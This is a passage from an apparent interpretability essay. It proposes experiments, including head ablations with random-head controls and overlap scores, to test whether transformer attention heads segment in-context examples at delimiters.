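Cho and colleagues neither removed the layer 2 heads nor checked whether the same ones attend to delimiters in other prompts. They did make that comparison for induction heads. For each pair of datasets, they counted how often each head qualified as an induction head that attends to the correct labels, and calculated the overlap:

$$S=\frac{2\sum_h \min\left(n_1(h),\,n_2(h)\right)}{\sum_h \left(n_1(h)+n_2(h)\right)}$$

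Here $n_1(h)$ and $n_2(h)$ are the counts for head *h* on the two datasets. The overlap is 1 if every head has the same count on both and 0 if no head qualifies on both. Cho and colleagues found considerable but incomplete overlap, so some of these heads are used in many tasks and others in only a few. The same calculation could compare the delimiter heads found on prompts that use newlines with those found on prompts that use "@". High overlap would suggest that the heads respond to whatever separates the examples, while low overlap would suggest that different heads specialise in different characters or that the model segments the two kinds of prompt differently.

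Of the paper's experiments, the one that came closest to disabling attention to delimiters stopped each forerunner token from attending to earlier forerunner tokens. In the SST-2 template, these tokens are all colons. Blocking this attention in every layer lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. But the forerunner tokens could still attend to the newlines and to the colons after "sentence", and the words of the final review could still attend to everything before them. The small drop therefore doesn't show that attention to delimiters is unimportant.

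An experiment on individual heads needs a comparison with other heads, since disabling any part of a network can do some harm. One task in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. A few heads seemed to collect information from the question, and when the researchers stopped them from attending to the question's words, accuracy was 35%, about what guessing among the three colours would give. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers gave an average accuracy of 49.9%, so only the 15-point difference can be credited to the heads under study. The study also found that another task relied on a different kind of head at the corresponding step, so a head's importance on one prompt may not carry over to the next.

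In a decisive test for segmenting heads, researchers would first use one set of prompts to find heads that write similar outputs to the residual stream for words in the same example and different outputs for words in different examples, after correcting for distance, as Allen-Zhu and Li did for attention. They would then check the same heads on new prompts with different delimiters, tasks and example lengths. It would help to include prompts with a newline in the middle of a review, because a head that responds to the token alone would put a boundary there, unlike one that responds to the structure of the prompt.

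Next, researchers would replace the chosen heads' outputs with those heads' average outputs on other prompts, and do the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Accuracy is a poor measure of the effect, since the model may lose accuracy for many reasons. A variation on Vegeto's method would be more specific. In a prompt with four examples, researchers could exchange the fourth for another of the same length and measure how much the vectors in the final review change. Text would still precede the review, so none of the review's words would become the new first token.

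If the chosen heads keep the examples apart, disabling them should make the final review's vectors depend more on the example before it. It should have much less effect on how the second half of a review depends on the first, because no boundary separates the halves. If disabling the random heads has the same effect, or if dependence rises equally everywhere, the chosen heads are probably doing something more general. If nothing changes, other heads might be supplying the same information, so the researchers would have to disable larger groups before ruling out segmentation.
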